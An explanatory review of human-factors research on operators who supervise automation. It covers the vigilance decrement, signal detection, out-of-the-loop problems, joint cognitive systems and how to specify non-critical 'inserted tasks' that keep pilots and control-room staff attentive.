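# Joint cognitive systems and the use of non-critical tasks to keep operators attentive

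## Why people lose attention when machines do the work

Operators of the US Air Force's MQ-1 Predator, a missile-carrying surveillance drone, could work shifts of up to twelve hours. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, automated systems kept the aircraft running for most of that time while operators watched and waited, sometimes monitoring a single house. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) quotes a former fighter pilot who described the job as hours of "trying to stay awake until someone walks out". It also cites a study of Predator crews in which 92% of pilots reported moderate to total boredom.

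Airline pilots in cruise and control-room staff in refineries both supervise reliable automation. They have little to do, and their attention drifts. One remedy is to give them inserted tasks, which are extra tasks the process could run without, such as filling in a log, pressing a button or finding a planted fault. Whether these tasks help depends on how the person and the machine share the work. The joint cognitive systems approach addresses this by designing the two as one unit.

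Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. One or more people program a computer from time to time and receive a steady flow of information from it, while the computer controls the process through its own sensors and actuators. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, distinguish this from monitoring. A supervisor may choose and carry out a plan for dealing with a failure, and decide from moment to moment whether the person or the computer has control. A monitor only scans displays until something looks wrong. In practice the two roles overlap, and in both, the operator goes longer without acting as the automation improves. Repeated checks find nothing wrong, and the work offers no reward for continuing to check.

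### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, radar operators became less likely to detect a signal the longer they had been on watch. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review of the research, reports that the loss was greatest when signals were brief, faint, simple and improbable. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with his 1948 clock test. Observers watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second and had to press a key when it jumped twice the usual distance, which it did rarely. The watch lasted two hours, and they missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. This decline in detecting rare signals over time on watch is called the vigilance decrement.

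The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens (*Ironies of Automation*, 1983). Half an hour is a rule of thumb, and the timing varies with the task. In a sonar experiment that Hart describes, responses to frequent probe tones began to fall off after two or three minutes. In two air traffic control studies, people became slower to notice conflicts between aircraft, and missed more of them, over two hours.

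A related idea is underload, a level of demand so low that performance suffers. Writers usually illustrate it with the Yerkes-Dodson law, an upside-down U in which performance is best at moderate workload and falls on either side. The original 1908 law was about arousal, and later writers replaced arousal with workload. Hart points out that the steep drops on record are at high workload, and that researchers knew little about low workload. A study of American air traffic controllers offers some field evidence for underload. It found that a high percentage of the errors due to poor planning or lapses of attention occurred when traffic was simple.

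Researchers still dispute whether people's attention declines over time when they monitor a system because the task offers too little stimulation or because it demands too much effort. One group of psychologists held that automation makes this decline more likely, however good the display is, because it moves the operator from active control to monitoring (reported in Wohleber et al., 2019, *Vigilance and Automation*).

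### How to measure detection

Signal detection theory distinguishes two possible meanings of "missed more signals". An operator's judgment about whether something is wrong has four possible outcomes. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a fault that does not exist is a false alarm, and passing a normal reading is a correct rejection.

Two measures come out of these counts. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the observer tells signals from noise. The criterion, written β, is how strong the evidence must be before the observer reports a signal. The usual formula for sensitivity is

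d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose an operator judges 1,100 readings in a session, of which 100 contain a fault and 1,000 are normal. Here is an invented first session, with two ways in which a later one might go worse:

| Session | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
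| Early in the watch | 84 | 16 | 160 | 840 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Later, more cautious | 50 | 50 | 23 | 977 | 2.0 | about 7 |
| Later, less sensitive | 69 | 31 | 310 | 690 | 1.0 | 1 |

In the early session the hit rate is 0.84, one standard deviation above the middle of the curve, and the false-alarm rate is 0.16, one below, so d′ is 2. The cautious operator is just as sensitive, but with β at 7 reports a fault only when the evidence is at least seven times likelier under a fault than under normal running, so misses rise and false alarms nearly vanish. The less sensitive operator is no more reluctant to report than before, but is worse at telling faults from normal readings. The cautious operator has the lowest hit rate, and would seem to have deteriorated the most if only hits were counted.

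The theory also gives a best value for the criterion. In the form that Gawron sets out, it is

best β = [P(normal) / P(fault)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

In the example, normal readings outnumber faults ten to one. If all four outcomes carry equal weight, the best β is 10, and the cautious operator who misses half the faults is closer to it than the one who catches 84. If one reading in ten thousand were a fault, the best β would be nearly 10,000. So rarity alone gives a sensible observer a reason to stop reporting doubtful cases, even without a lapse of attention. The best β is lower when a miss can kill people, but operators will lower their own β only if they feel those stakes. Critics doubt that real observers are as rational as the theory assumes, or that the evidence follows normal curves, but the theory is still very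 useful for describing what changed.

### Out of the loop

Operators also come to trust a machine that performs well for long stretches, sometimes so much that they stop checking it properly. This literature calls that complacency, and complacent operators are slower to detect failures. Kaber and Endsley note that complacency usually sets in where the automation is highly reliable, and give the example of a Boeing 747 that was losing power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not know anything was wrong until the autopilot could no longer do so. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it, seconds before it would have hit the water.

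That pilot lacked situational awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley (2000) analyses step by step an accident at Cali, Colombia, that involved all three. The crew of a Boeing 757 had permission to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which their map marked with the letter R. They typed R into the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along a programmed route. In its database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. More than a minute passed before the pilots noticed. They then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened, turned back towards their course, and kept descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how close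 the ground was, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

People who must take over from automation they have only been watching do worse than people who were in control all along. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. They notice failures later, take longer to understand the situation, and may have lost some of the skill they need. As a system becomes more reliable and robust, its operators' awareness falls, which makes them less likely to be able to take over when they have to. Endsley (2017) calls this the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy*.

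### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, drawing mostly on process plants. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer did not know how to automate, often with little support for doing them. The two most important are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

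Operators need skill to take over from a machine, and that skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, whereas a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring may become a novice again. Yet operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they should be more skilled than average.

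Passive monitoring also makes it harder for operators to know the current state of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has been monitoring passively when an alarm sounds lacks that feel and must act on very little information. This may not matter much if the process can wait several minutes or shut itself down safely, but an aircraft in flight can do neither.

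Bainbridge argues that monitoring is also a problem, because the company installs a computer that does the job better than a person and then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more variables, faster and by more exact rules, the operator can't verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She also noticed that the first generation of monitors had been manual operators and relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which seldom needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

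### How much control to leave with the operator

Bainbridge argued from cases and the psychology of skill. Later experiments varied how much of the work people kept. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and varied how much control people had over the decisions. When the expert system failed, people with low situational awareness took longer to decide what to do. The amount of control they had held before the failure was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss most probably to the shift from active to passive processing, because people are less aware of a situation when they follow someone else's reasoning than when they do the reasoning themselves.

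Kaber and Endsley then tried ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes drifted to the centre of a screen. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation handed control back without warning three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about the state of the game. In normal running, people dealt with the most targets when they made the plans and the computer helped to carry them out. They missed the most targets under manual control. But Endsley reports that people recovered most slowly from a failure when the automation had let them queue up tasks in advance, which left them furthest out of the loop. A level of automation chosen for its performance in normal running may therefore be a poor choice for recovering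 from failures.

Operators may stay more attentive if they keep even one decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked a course and monitored instruments by hand while a computer did some or all of the targeting. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when the computer found the target and they decided whether to fire than when the computer did all the targeting.

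### Four hours with almost nothing to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which each participant supervised several simulated drones for four hours, and the system prompted them for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart's thesis, from the same laboratory, describes what appears to be the same experiment in much more detail. Each operator had four vehicles that found, tracked and destroyed targets with the help of an automated planner. The mission had four targets, and one became discoverable each hour. The laboratory tested 39 people, three to a room, and obtained complete data from 30. Participants had phones, snacks, books, the internet and one another's company, and a camera recorded where they directed their attention.

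On average, operators spent 34% of the time attending only to the mission, 22% attending to it while doing something else, and 44% distracted. Undivided attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. Reaction times to system-generated events nevertheless tended to get shorter over the four hours.

The operators also made work for themselves by creating extra searches and redoing schedules unasked. The mission required them to be busy 1.87% of the time, but they were busy 11.4% of the time. The three groups, which were prompted at different intervals, did not differ significantly in how busy they were, so the experiment could not show whether performance collapses at the idle end of the upside-down U.

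The best performer, a 19-year-old student who did not play video games, gave the mission her undivided attention 75% of the time. The runner-up scored only 1% worse despite being distracted for about a third of the session. He spent much of that time in a two-hour political argument with someone else in the room, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour during it. Two of the eight top performers were distracted around 70% of the time. Cummings and colleagues concluded that operators can manage the distraction such work brings by switching their attention efficiently. Eight people are a small group to generalise from, and the experiment did not include a sudden failure of the automation, when a supervisor matters most.

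Busier operators found and destroyed targets faster, but each extra percentage point of busy time went with a fall of about 0.6 points in the share of time that the drones kept track of their targets, because the operators' changes interrupted a planner that did better when left alone. Busier operators also gave less accurate answers when the command centre asked them about the state of the mission. These are correlations among people who chose their own extra work, so they don't show whether extra work assigned by someone else would keep an operator ready to take over. Cummings told MIT News that occasional busywork might keep an operator engaged, but Bainbridge had already noted that people made to keep a log, the classic form of such work, can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

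## Treating the operator and the machine as one system

In *Cognitive systems engineering*, first published in 1983, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) proposed studying an operator and a machine by what they accomplish together. Earlier research on people at machines had dealt mostly with the physical side of the work, but Hollnagel and Woods were interested in knowledge and planning. They introduced the idea of a cognitive system, an adaptive system that uses what it knows about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. A person is a cognitive system, and a person and a machine working together form a joint cognitive system.

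Operators have a mental model of the machine they work with. Hollnagel and Woods pointed out that the machine also contains a model of its operator, because its designer assumed the operator would have particular abilities. A console that shows forty steady readings for twelve hours suits an operator whose attention never fades. The designer has to make the machine's model of its operator match the people who will actually use it.

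In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods used an imaginary expert system to show what goes wrong when designers think only about the machine. Its designers judge it by how often its answers are right. The user enters the data it requests, then accepts or overrides its solution, and so serves as an interface between the program and the world. The user is still responsible for the outcome, but in practice can only accept everything, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious, or find grounds for rejecting everything. Woods also asked how users would recognise a bad solution once they had stopped solving such problems themselves. He quoted a complaint that when circuit-layout software finished with five wires unconnected, the engineer had to rethink the whole layout because nobody could tell why the program had put the other parts where it did.

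Woods proposed judging the person and the machine by their joint performance, which should be better than either could manage alone. The best machine doesn't always give the best joint performance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector checks 10,000 readings, 10 of which are faulty. A very sensitive setting flags all 10 faults and 490 normal readings. An operator who has learned that 49 alarms in 50 are false may check them hastily and miss five real faults. A stricter setting flags nine faults and nine normal readings. With only 18 alarms to check, the operator may well confirm all nine faults, so the pair catches more faults even though the detector alone catches fewer. Woods and a colleague had analysed such pairs mathematically and found that joint performance depends mainly on the detector's criterion and on the person's workload and monitoring strategy.

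### Control as the measure

Hollnagel and Woods developed the approach in two books (2005 and 2006) that treat cognition as a matter of control. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2005 book's models to airliners and describes control as a loop. The crew act on the aircraft based on their understanding of the situation. Their actions, together with outside disturbances such as wind or a failing part, produce events, and feedback about those events changes the crew's understanding. The joint system is in control as long as the loop keeps the aircraft close to its goals despite the disturbances.

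Psychologists usually explain an operator's performance in terms of workload and situational awareness, which describe one person's mind. Hollnagel wanted an alternative based on what an observer can see people and machines do in their normal surroundings. The drawback for monitoring work is that, while the automation works, an aircraft is under good control whether or not the pilots are paying attention, so an observer can see the difference only when something disturbs the flight.

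The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), design guidance from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, gives an example from Hollnagel. If the joint system is the pilots and their automation, air traffic control is outside it, but if the system includes both pilots and controllers, only the airlines, airports and other parties are outside. A change that helps the smaller system can burden the larger one. For example, pilots who steer around a storm make their own flight safer but make the controller's traffic harder to manage.

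### Four modes of control

An invented flight can illustrate Hollnagel's models. A twin-engine airliner is cruising at 37,000 feet at night, two hours from its destination. The autopilot and automatic throttle are flying it, and for the past hour the two pilots have only watched. The oil temperature in the right engine starts to rise, and a few minutes later a warning comes on and the crew must shut that engine down. The aircraft cannot stay at 37,000 feet on one engine.

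Hollnagel's contextual control model distinguishes four modes by how much control the joint system has. The modes differ in how much time people feel they have, how they choose what to do, how many goals they consider and how carefully they check the result.

| Mode | Time available, as the crew sees it | Basis for choosing an action | What the crew might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Too little | Almost random | Silence alerts and move controls without a plan, perhaps shutting down the wrong engine |
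| Opportunistic | Just enough | Habit, or whatever stands out | Deal with the most prominent alert and turn towards a familiar airport |
| Tactical | Enough | Plans, procedures and experience | Run the shutdown checklist, request a lower altitude and plan a diversion |
| Strategic | Plenty | Predictions | Also compare weather, fuel and runways at several airports for the time when the aircraft would arrive |

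A crew in scrambled mode pursues one goal and hardly checks whether its actions have worked, while a crew in strategic mode handles several goals and evaluates the results thoroughly. People move between modes as events unfold, and Hollnagel thought the direction depends largely on how much time they believe they have. In scrambled mode, a wrong action uses up time and makes another wrong action more likely, but a right one brings the goal closer, so people feel they have more time and can begin to plan.

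In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (2001), Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues tested the model with 24 teams of four, mostly students. Each team ran a simulated gas network for about an hour while customers' demand changed without warning. A researcher used the recordings to assign each minute to one of the model's control modes. If the modes form a scale, teams should move along it one step at a time. The teams changed mode 280 times in total, and only five of those changes skipped a step. The team gained control in 127 of the changes, so control did not simply decline over the sessions. Teams that shared a room spent more time in tactical control than teams whose members were in separate rooms. The evidence for step-by-step movement is slightly weaker than it looks, because someone sorting consecutive minutes on an ordered scale may be inclined to see gradual change.

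### Four layers of activity

While the modes describe how much control the joint system has, Hollnagel's extended control model describes what the system is controlling and divides the work into four simultaneous loops.

Tracking is the fastest layer. In the invented flight, the autopilot tracks by moving the control surfaces to hold the aircraft's heading and altitude. Regulating supplies the values to hold, such as a speed or an altitude. The flight management system does most of this in cruise, but a pilot can select a different value. Monitoring covers the whole plan. The pilots compare fuel and position with what they expected, check the weather ahead and revise the route if necessary. Targeting sets the goals, including which airport to fly to and which risks to accept. Each layer sets objectives for the one below it and receives feedback from it.

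In quiet cruise the machine does nearly all the tracking and regulating. The pilots keep the monitoring and targeting, which may require no action for hours, so their attention can drift without any visible effect. When an engine overheats, they suddenly have work on all four layers of control. They pull back a thrust lever, choose a new speed and altitude, plan a descent and decide where to land. The division of labour may also change, because a pilot has to track the speed by hand if the automatic throttle disconnects.

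Woltjer and colleagues used both models to analyse airline crews in a flight simulator. Twelve crews approached an airport in a Boeing 747. Wind and poor visibility forced them to abandon the landing, the autopilot stopped following the selected heading, and a bird strike then disabled one engine and damaged two more. Another ten crews took off from Amsterdam in an Airbus A330 with a storm approaching. An engine's oil temperature rose, and a lightning strike left the automatic throttle working only in some modes, a fault the aircraft's manuals did not cover. Industry experts scored each crew by the share of expected actions it carried out.

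The researchers examined nine of the 747 crews in detail. On the second approach, the three crews with the most strategic control each scored 75%, and the crew closest to scrambled control scored 13%. That crew had turned towards the runway early and left itself too little time. Better crews made time, then discussed what they saw and acted on their decisions. One weaker crew talked at length about its damaged engines without deciding what to do.

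In the A330, several crews got stuck in short-term planning about their engines and nearby weather. They did not discuss where to land until they were close to Amsterdam, where the storm surprised them again. The crews with the highest scores for anticipation gathered information early and went to Brussels, though this is partly because one of the six items in the score was not landing at Amsterdam. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to identify the modes, and they picked the nine 747 crews from the top and bottom of the ratings, which increases the contrast. Neither scenario began in cruise. Still, crews did well when they moved often between the layers, and a pilot who has been idle for an hour has to start doing so suddenly.

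### Fitts's list and the objection to substitution

Engineers already had a simpler method for dividing work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air navigation and traffic control, compared what people do well, such as improvising and using judgement, with what machines do well, such as repeating a task exactly. The designer lists the functions a system needs and gives each one to whichever does it better. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object that engineers have always made this comparison in technological terms, which makes people look like unreliable machines. Fitts did write of "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". IFATCA reads him more kindly, noting that he valued people's flexibility and advised giving them tasks that provide activity.

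Allocation by list also overlooks that a machine that takes over one task changes the tasks around it and creates new ones. The crew at Cali, for example, no longer had to work out a course by hand, but they had to know what the letter R stood for in a database. Hollnagel and Woods rejected from the start the assumption that work consists of separate parts, and that a designer can give one to a machine without changing the others.

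Hollnagel and Dekker describe anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a particular window and opened it. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it every time. The designers had imagined one way of working, and staff adapted the equipment to the work they actually did. Hollnagel and Dekker think this is common, and that systems function largely because people vary what they do. If so, designing out that variation takes away something the system depends on.

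Automation can also change how much work an organisation expects from its staff. The 2006 book's law of stretched systems states that people soon use any improvement to work more intensely or at a faster pace. For example, automation leaves two pilots with too little to do in cruise, and this becomes a reason to have only one at the controls. IFATCA's guidance describes a European project to study this arrangement on long flights, with the other pilot resting during cruise.

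The objection still allows for handing a whole job to a machine, and Woods accepted that automation could be the right answer where the problem is a dangerous environment. IFATCA goes further. It prefers the word "technology" to "automation", and recommends that designers abandon scales of automation altogether because the top of such a scale is a system without an operator. That recommendation seems too strong. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, people performed differently at different levels of automation, and a designer can use that information without making full automation the goal.

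### What the machine must show and accept

The 2006 book lists four kinds of support that a joint cognitive system needs. IFATCA reprints the list for people who design or buy air traffic control equipment. In the invented flight, the four kinds of support would work as follows.

Observability means feedback that gives insight into a process. A display could plot the right engine's oil temperature over the past hour beside the left engine's and show where the trend is heading, so the pilots might notice the problem before the warning. Directability means people can redirect the machine's activities and priorities as the situation changes, for example by having the autopilot begin a descent at a speed they choose. Support for directing attention helps people refocus when something changes. The machine needs some measure of where the pilots' attention already is and whether this is a good moment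 to interrupt. Support for shifting perspectives brings in other points of view, such as a reminder about the weather at the destination for a crew absorbed in the engine problem.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show what can happen without the first two. According to Hollnagel and Dekker, software meant to smooth out differences from earlier models could push the aircraft's nose down, and neither pilots nor airlines knew it existed. The pilots repeatedly tried to retake control, but the software kept pushing the nose down.

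Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, turn this literature into fourteen rules of thumb for designers. They drew on 120 articles and revised the rules after two rounds of trials with practitioners, eight in the first and thirteen in the second. Several rules define observability more exactly. The display should show which mode the machine is in and what would make it change, explain how it reached its current output, and let people predict what it will do next. It should also let people see when the machine has misjudged its surroundings, even though the machine cannot detect this. The paper's example is a self-driving car with mud on its sensors, which may register a clear road as full of obstacles.

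Three of the rules concern the balance of initiative. People must be able to take full control, and to do more or less of the work as circumstances require, with enough spare time to step in. The machine should be no more assertive than necessary. Jalaeian and colleagues rank assertiveness in seven steps, from doing nothing, through displaying, highlighting and recommending, up to interrupting, stopping the work and taking over. An AI tool that filters information or draws an inference counts as at least moderately assertive, since a misleading suggestion can make people perform worse. The practitioners commented on how usable and clear the rules were, but nobody has yet shown that following them improves joint performance, a test that Jalaeian and colleagues call for.

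IFATCA applies similar ideas to the arrival of AI in control rooms. It advises buyers to begin with the reason for the project, including whether the equipment gives controllers enough control. Buyers then rate the equipment's effect on ten areas of controller competence from −2 to +2, study how controllers actually think through their work, and test the equipment under conditions such as heavy traffic and bad weather. For AI in particular, IFATCA recommends models that controllers can interpret and question. A system might offer a few options instead of a single answer, but in busy traffic the extra choice could overload the controller. IFATCA represents controllers, who have an interest in keeping their role, and it supports its case more with experience and argument than with experiments. Researchers have also built new models for more autonomous machines. With Lundberg and Johansson's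 Joint Control Framework, for example, analysts describe episodes in which control may pass back and forth between people and machines, and look for changes at the "joints" where they communicate.

### Where inserted tasks fit

None of this work recommends inserted tasks in the material discussed here. Where failures of attention are the problem, Woods's article instead proposes an aid that helps the person focus on the data that matter at that moment. The abstract of the 1983 paper is about matching the machine to its user, and the four kinds of support from the 2006 book do not include giving people extra work. Neither IFATCA nor Jalaeian and colleagues suggest inserted tasks. A designer may still argue for one from the approach's principles, but the argument would be the designer's own.

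Woods came closest to the subject when he criticised a plan for medical software. Its designers wanted doctors to accept the program's advice, and suggested letting them enter the facts they thought important, "even if they are not used internally". Woods thought that if users resisted a system, the designers had probably coupled person and machine badly, for instance by letting the machine control the exchange. The data entry was meant to win acceptance, not to hold attention, but the criticism also applies to a log that nobody reads, because it gives the operator something to do without improving the poor coupling.

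The approach favours an active operator. People in the control loop update their understanding by acting and seeing what follows, so an operator who never acts gets less of that feedback. IFATCA requires new designs to keep operators actively involved in control, because no designer can foresee every surprise. It applies this to quiet periods too, since automating simple, routine tasks helps a busy controller but may leave one with little traffic less engaged and less aware of the situation. IFATCA suggests that adaptive automation might solve this by taking over routine work when traffic is heavy and leaving it with the controller when traffic is light. The controller would then stay occupied with work that the system needs anyway.

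Other principles count against make-work. Under Woods's criterion, a task is justified by improving joint performance, so making the operator more alert is not enough if the operator and machine together detect no more faults and recover no better. A prompt that halts the work until someone acknowledges it is an interruption, the third most assertive step on Jalaeian and colleagues' scale, and they would keep interruptions to a minimum. The 2006 book defines skill as the ability to adapt one's behaviour to changing circumstances in pursuit of a goal, and operators don't practise that ability by giving the same response every time.

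The extended control model suggests a way to tell useful extra tasks from useless ones, although Hollnagel did not use it this way. Asking a cruising crew where they would land if an engine failed at that moment makes them check the weather and reconsider their options, which involves monitoring and targeting, two of the model's four layers. Pressing a button to confirm that they are awake involves none of the four, though a missed press may reveal that a pilot has fallen asleep.

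## What an inserted task is and how one is specified

An inserted task is non-critical because the process can run without it, but it may still be closely related to the process. Whether an activity counts as inserted depends on the equipment. Working out an aircraft's position by hand was part of the primary task when the crew had no other way of knowing where they were. It becomes an inserted task once a computer calculates the position continuously and the pilots repeat the calculation mainly to stay involved.

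### Five kinds of inserted task

Some inserted tasks are real work that the automation would otherwise do. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Their mistakes during that period have real consequences, so the task is non-critical only in the sense that they can hand it back to the automation. Some operators want such work. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

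Records and callouts are a second kind. A control-room operator writes down the level in a tank every hour, or a pilot says the altitude aloud. The process doesn't need the operator's written record if a computer already stores the level and nobody acts on the written copy. Some similar-sounding callouts, however, are part of the primary task. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, noted that controllers often ask pilots to confirm critical information, because it is hard to be sure someone has noticed and remembered a fact. Controllers rely on the answers to catch errors.

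With a response prompt, a lamp comes on every few minutes and the operator presses a button. The process doesn't need the press, which shows only that somebody is there. Fitts and colleagues borrowed a measure of information from communication theory. The information in a message depends on how many messages were possible, and a choice among N equally likely messages carries log₂ N bits. The operator either presses the button or doesn't, so the response carries at most one bit.

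Unrelated stimulating tasks, such as a quiz question or a puzzle, are always make-work, since nothing in the process depends on the answer.

Planted items are different because the operator can't tell at the time that they are non-critical. A computer might add a picture of a gun to the X-ray image of a harmless bag. Missing it endangers nobody, but the screener has to treat it as real. Bainbridge reported that people often suggested raising the rate of signals artificially to keep operators attentive. She thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Her objection doesn't apply to the false gun, which doesn't make the X-ray machine look unreliable, but a planted autopilot fault may well make pilots trust the autopilot less.

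### Fitts, Wiener and Curry, and Bainbridge on added tasks

In a 1951 report edited by Paul Fitts, ten psychologists considered an air traffic control system that would run automatically while people monitored it and took over in an emergency. Whoever took over would have to know what the traffic had been doing, but the psychologists called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping someone alert.

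They concluded that "Human tasks should provide activity" and that operators should have active rather than passive roles. Activity helps people stay alert, follow the situation, learn, and keep their skills. They also wanted the tasks to be intrinsically interesting, but knew of no simple rules for achieving this.

This advice was about which jobs to give people and did not recommend adding tasks to a monitoring job. Fitts and colleagues preferred to have machines monitor people, for example by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They called the conclusion about activity well supported, but elsewhere in the report they treated people's inability to monitor automatic equipment efficiently as a hypothesis that researchers still had to test, perhaps by surveying power plants and military lookout posts.

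*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) includes a guideline that when automation has reduced the demands on the operator to a low level, designers should provide duties that keep the operator involved and resistant to distraction. Many others had already recommended adding tasks, but Wiener and Curry thought it extremely important that the added duties be "meaningful (not 'make-work') and directed toward the primary task itself". Wiener (1993) reprinted the guideline in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*.

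A task can meet one of these conditions without the other. A crossword may be meaningful to a pilot who enjoys crosswords, but it has nothing to do with flying. Copying oil pressures into a log that nobody reads is directed toward the aircraft, but it is hard to call it meaningful. Wiener and Curry did not define "meaningful", and their guideline was a judgement, not an experimental result. In the same paper, they listed as open questions whether artificial signals, or extra work on top of complex monitoring, would improve or degrade monitoring.

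Bainbridge pointed out that people can log numbers without noticing them, so a task's relevance alone is not enough. She cited no experiment for this, but someone who copies 412 from a dial has to remember it only until it is on paper, and doesn't need to know whether 412 is normal.

Fitts and colleagues distinguished three ways of using a dial. An observer can check that all is well, get a rough qualitative indication, or read an exact number, depending partly on the question the observer has in mind. An ordinary log requires only the exact number. A better one would also require the operator to say whether the number is where it should be, which takes a comparison. Even recording the number alone is better than ticking a box. The checklist guidelines that Wiener reprints recommend that crews respond with an item's value or desired status instead of just "checked" or "set".

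### What the designer has to choose

In fifteen guidelines for measures against human error, Wiener first asks whether the measure is necessary and what well-defined problem it would reduce. Saying that it is "good for safety" isn't enough. Wiener also tells designers to look for an easier or less invasive way of doing the same thing. One possibility is to change the job itself. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) sorts the remedies for inattentive drivers into six areas, and the first is to avoid the supervisory role altogether. A designer who still wants to add a task has seven choices to make.

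The first thing to specify about an inserted task is how relevant it should be to the primary task. A practical test is whether the operator could still do the inserted task with the displays covered. If so, it doesn't require any knowledge of the process.

The task also has to use one of the operator's senses and a mental faculty. A written question takes the operator's eyes off the instruments. A spoken one leaves the eyes free but may interfere with conversation and the radio, like the voice warnings that Wiener discusses. People doing hard mental work can attend effectively to only one problem at a time, according to Fitts and colleagues. Wiener and Curry observed that pilots absorbed in a difficult turn onto a course may neglect their airspeed, and a demanding sum could have the same effect whether the pilot hears it or reads it.

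The length and frequency of an inserted task should be specified together. A one-minute task every ten minutes and a ten-minute task every hundred minutes both take up 10% of the watch, but the longer task could leave the process unwatched for ten minutes at a stretch and then leave the operator with nothing to do for 90 minutes.

An inserted task can be scheduled at fixed times, at random times, or in response to a trigger. Operators can anticipate a task that comes every hour, so they may let their attention drift until it is nearly due. A random task is harder to anticipate but may arrive at a bad moment. The trigger can be an event in the process, such as passing a waypoint, or the operator's state, such as a long spell without touching the controls. Wiener and Curry warned that in most complex systems a computer has great difficulty sensing when the demands on an operator are too high,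 so it may fail to hold a task back when it should. They also noted that monitoring generally takes second place to tasks triggered by an event. An inserted task that arrives with a chime and a deadline may therefore displace the monitoring it was meant to support.

The operator should be able to drop an inserted task at once. A quiz question is easy to abandon, but a long calculation is harder because the operator loses the intermediate results and may be tempted to finish. If the task is to control the process by hand, the operator has to return control to the automation before stopping.

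The designer also decides what happens if the operator misses the task. The machine might do nothing, repeat the request, alert a colleague or bring the process to a safe state. A missed task is ambiguous, since the operator may be asleep or dealing with a real fault. A stronger consequence gives a busy operator more reason to attend to the inserted task first. Wiener preferred measures that don't expose crews to punishment, and a record of missed tasks that goes to management could easily expose them to it.

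Finally, the operator may or may not know what the task is for. Wiener advised designers to consult the people affected, explain the reason and expected benefit, and never introduce a procedure they believe crews will not follow. Planted items require secrecy only about which items are false, so staff can know that the employer plants them and why.

Wiener also advised that paperwork should help the crew, and that if it doesn't, someone else may be able to take it over. He recommended that designers test a measure before introducing it, in a simulator if possible, and again once it is in use. He admitted that subtle measures are harder to test than equipment, for which the industry can count alerts and near misses. *Boredom in the Workplace*, a review of research on boredom and attention, likewise concludes that better system and task design could reduce boredom but that other remedies need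 more development and evaluation.

### A task for a four-hour cruise

Suppose that a twin-engine airliner will cruise on autopilot for four hours. Its computer tracks position and fuel and warns of a shortage, so the flight could continue without any further check. The airline wants to give the pilots something to do. It is considering a fuel-and-position check and a trivia question, such as which river runs through Budapest. It might specify them like this:

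| Choice | Fuel-and-position check | Trivia question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Uses the fuel, the position and the flight plan | None |
| Sense and faculty | Eyes on the instruments; comparison, arithmetic and prediction | Eyes on a tablet; recall of general knowledge |
| Length and frequency | Two minutes, about every half hour | Twenty seconds, about every ten minutes |
| Timing | Triggered by passing a waypoint | Random |
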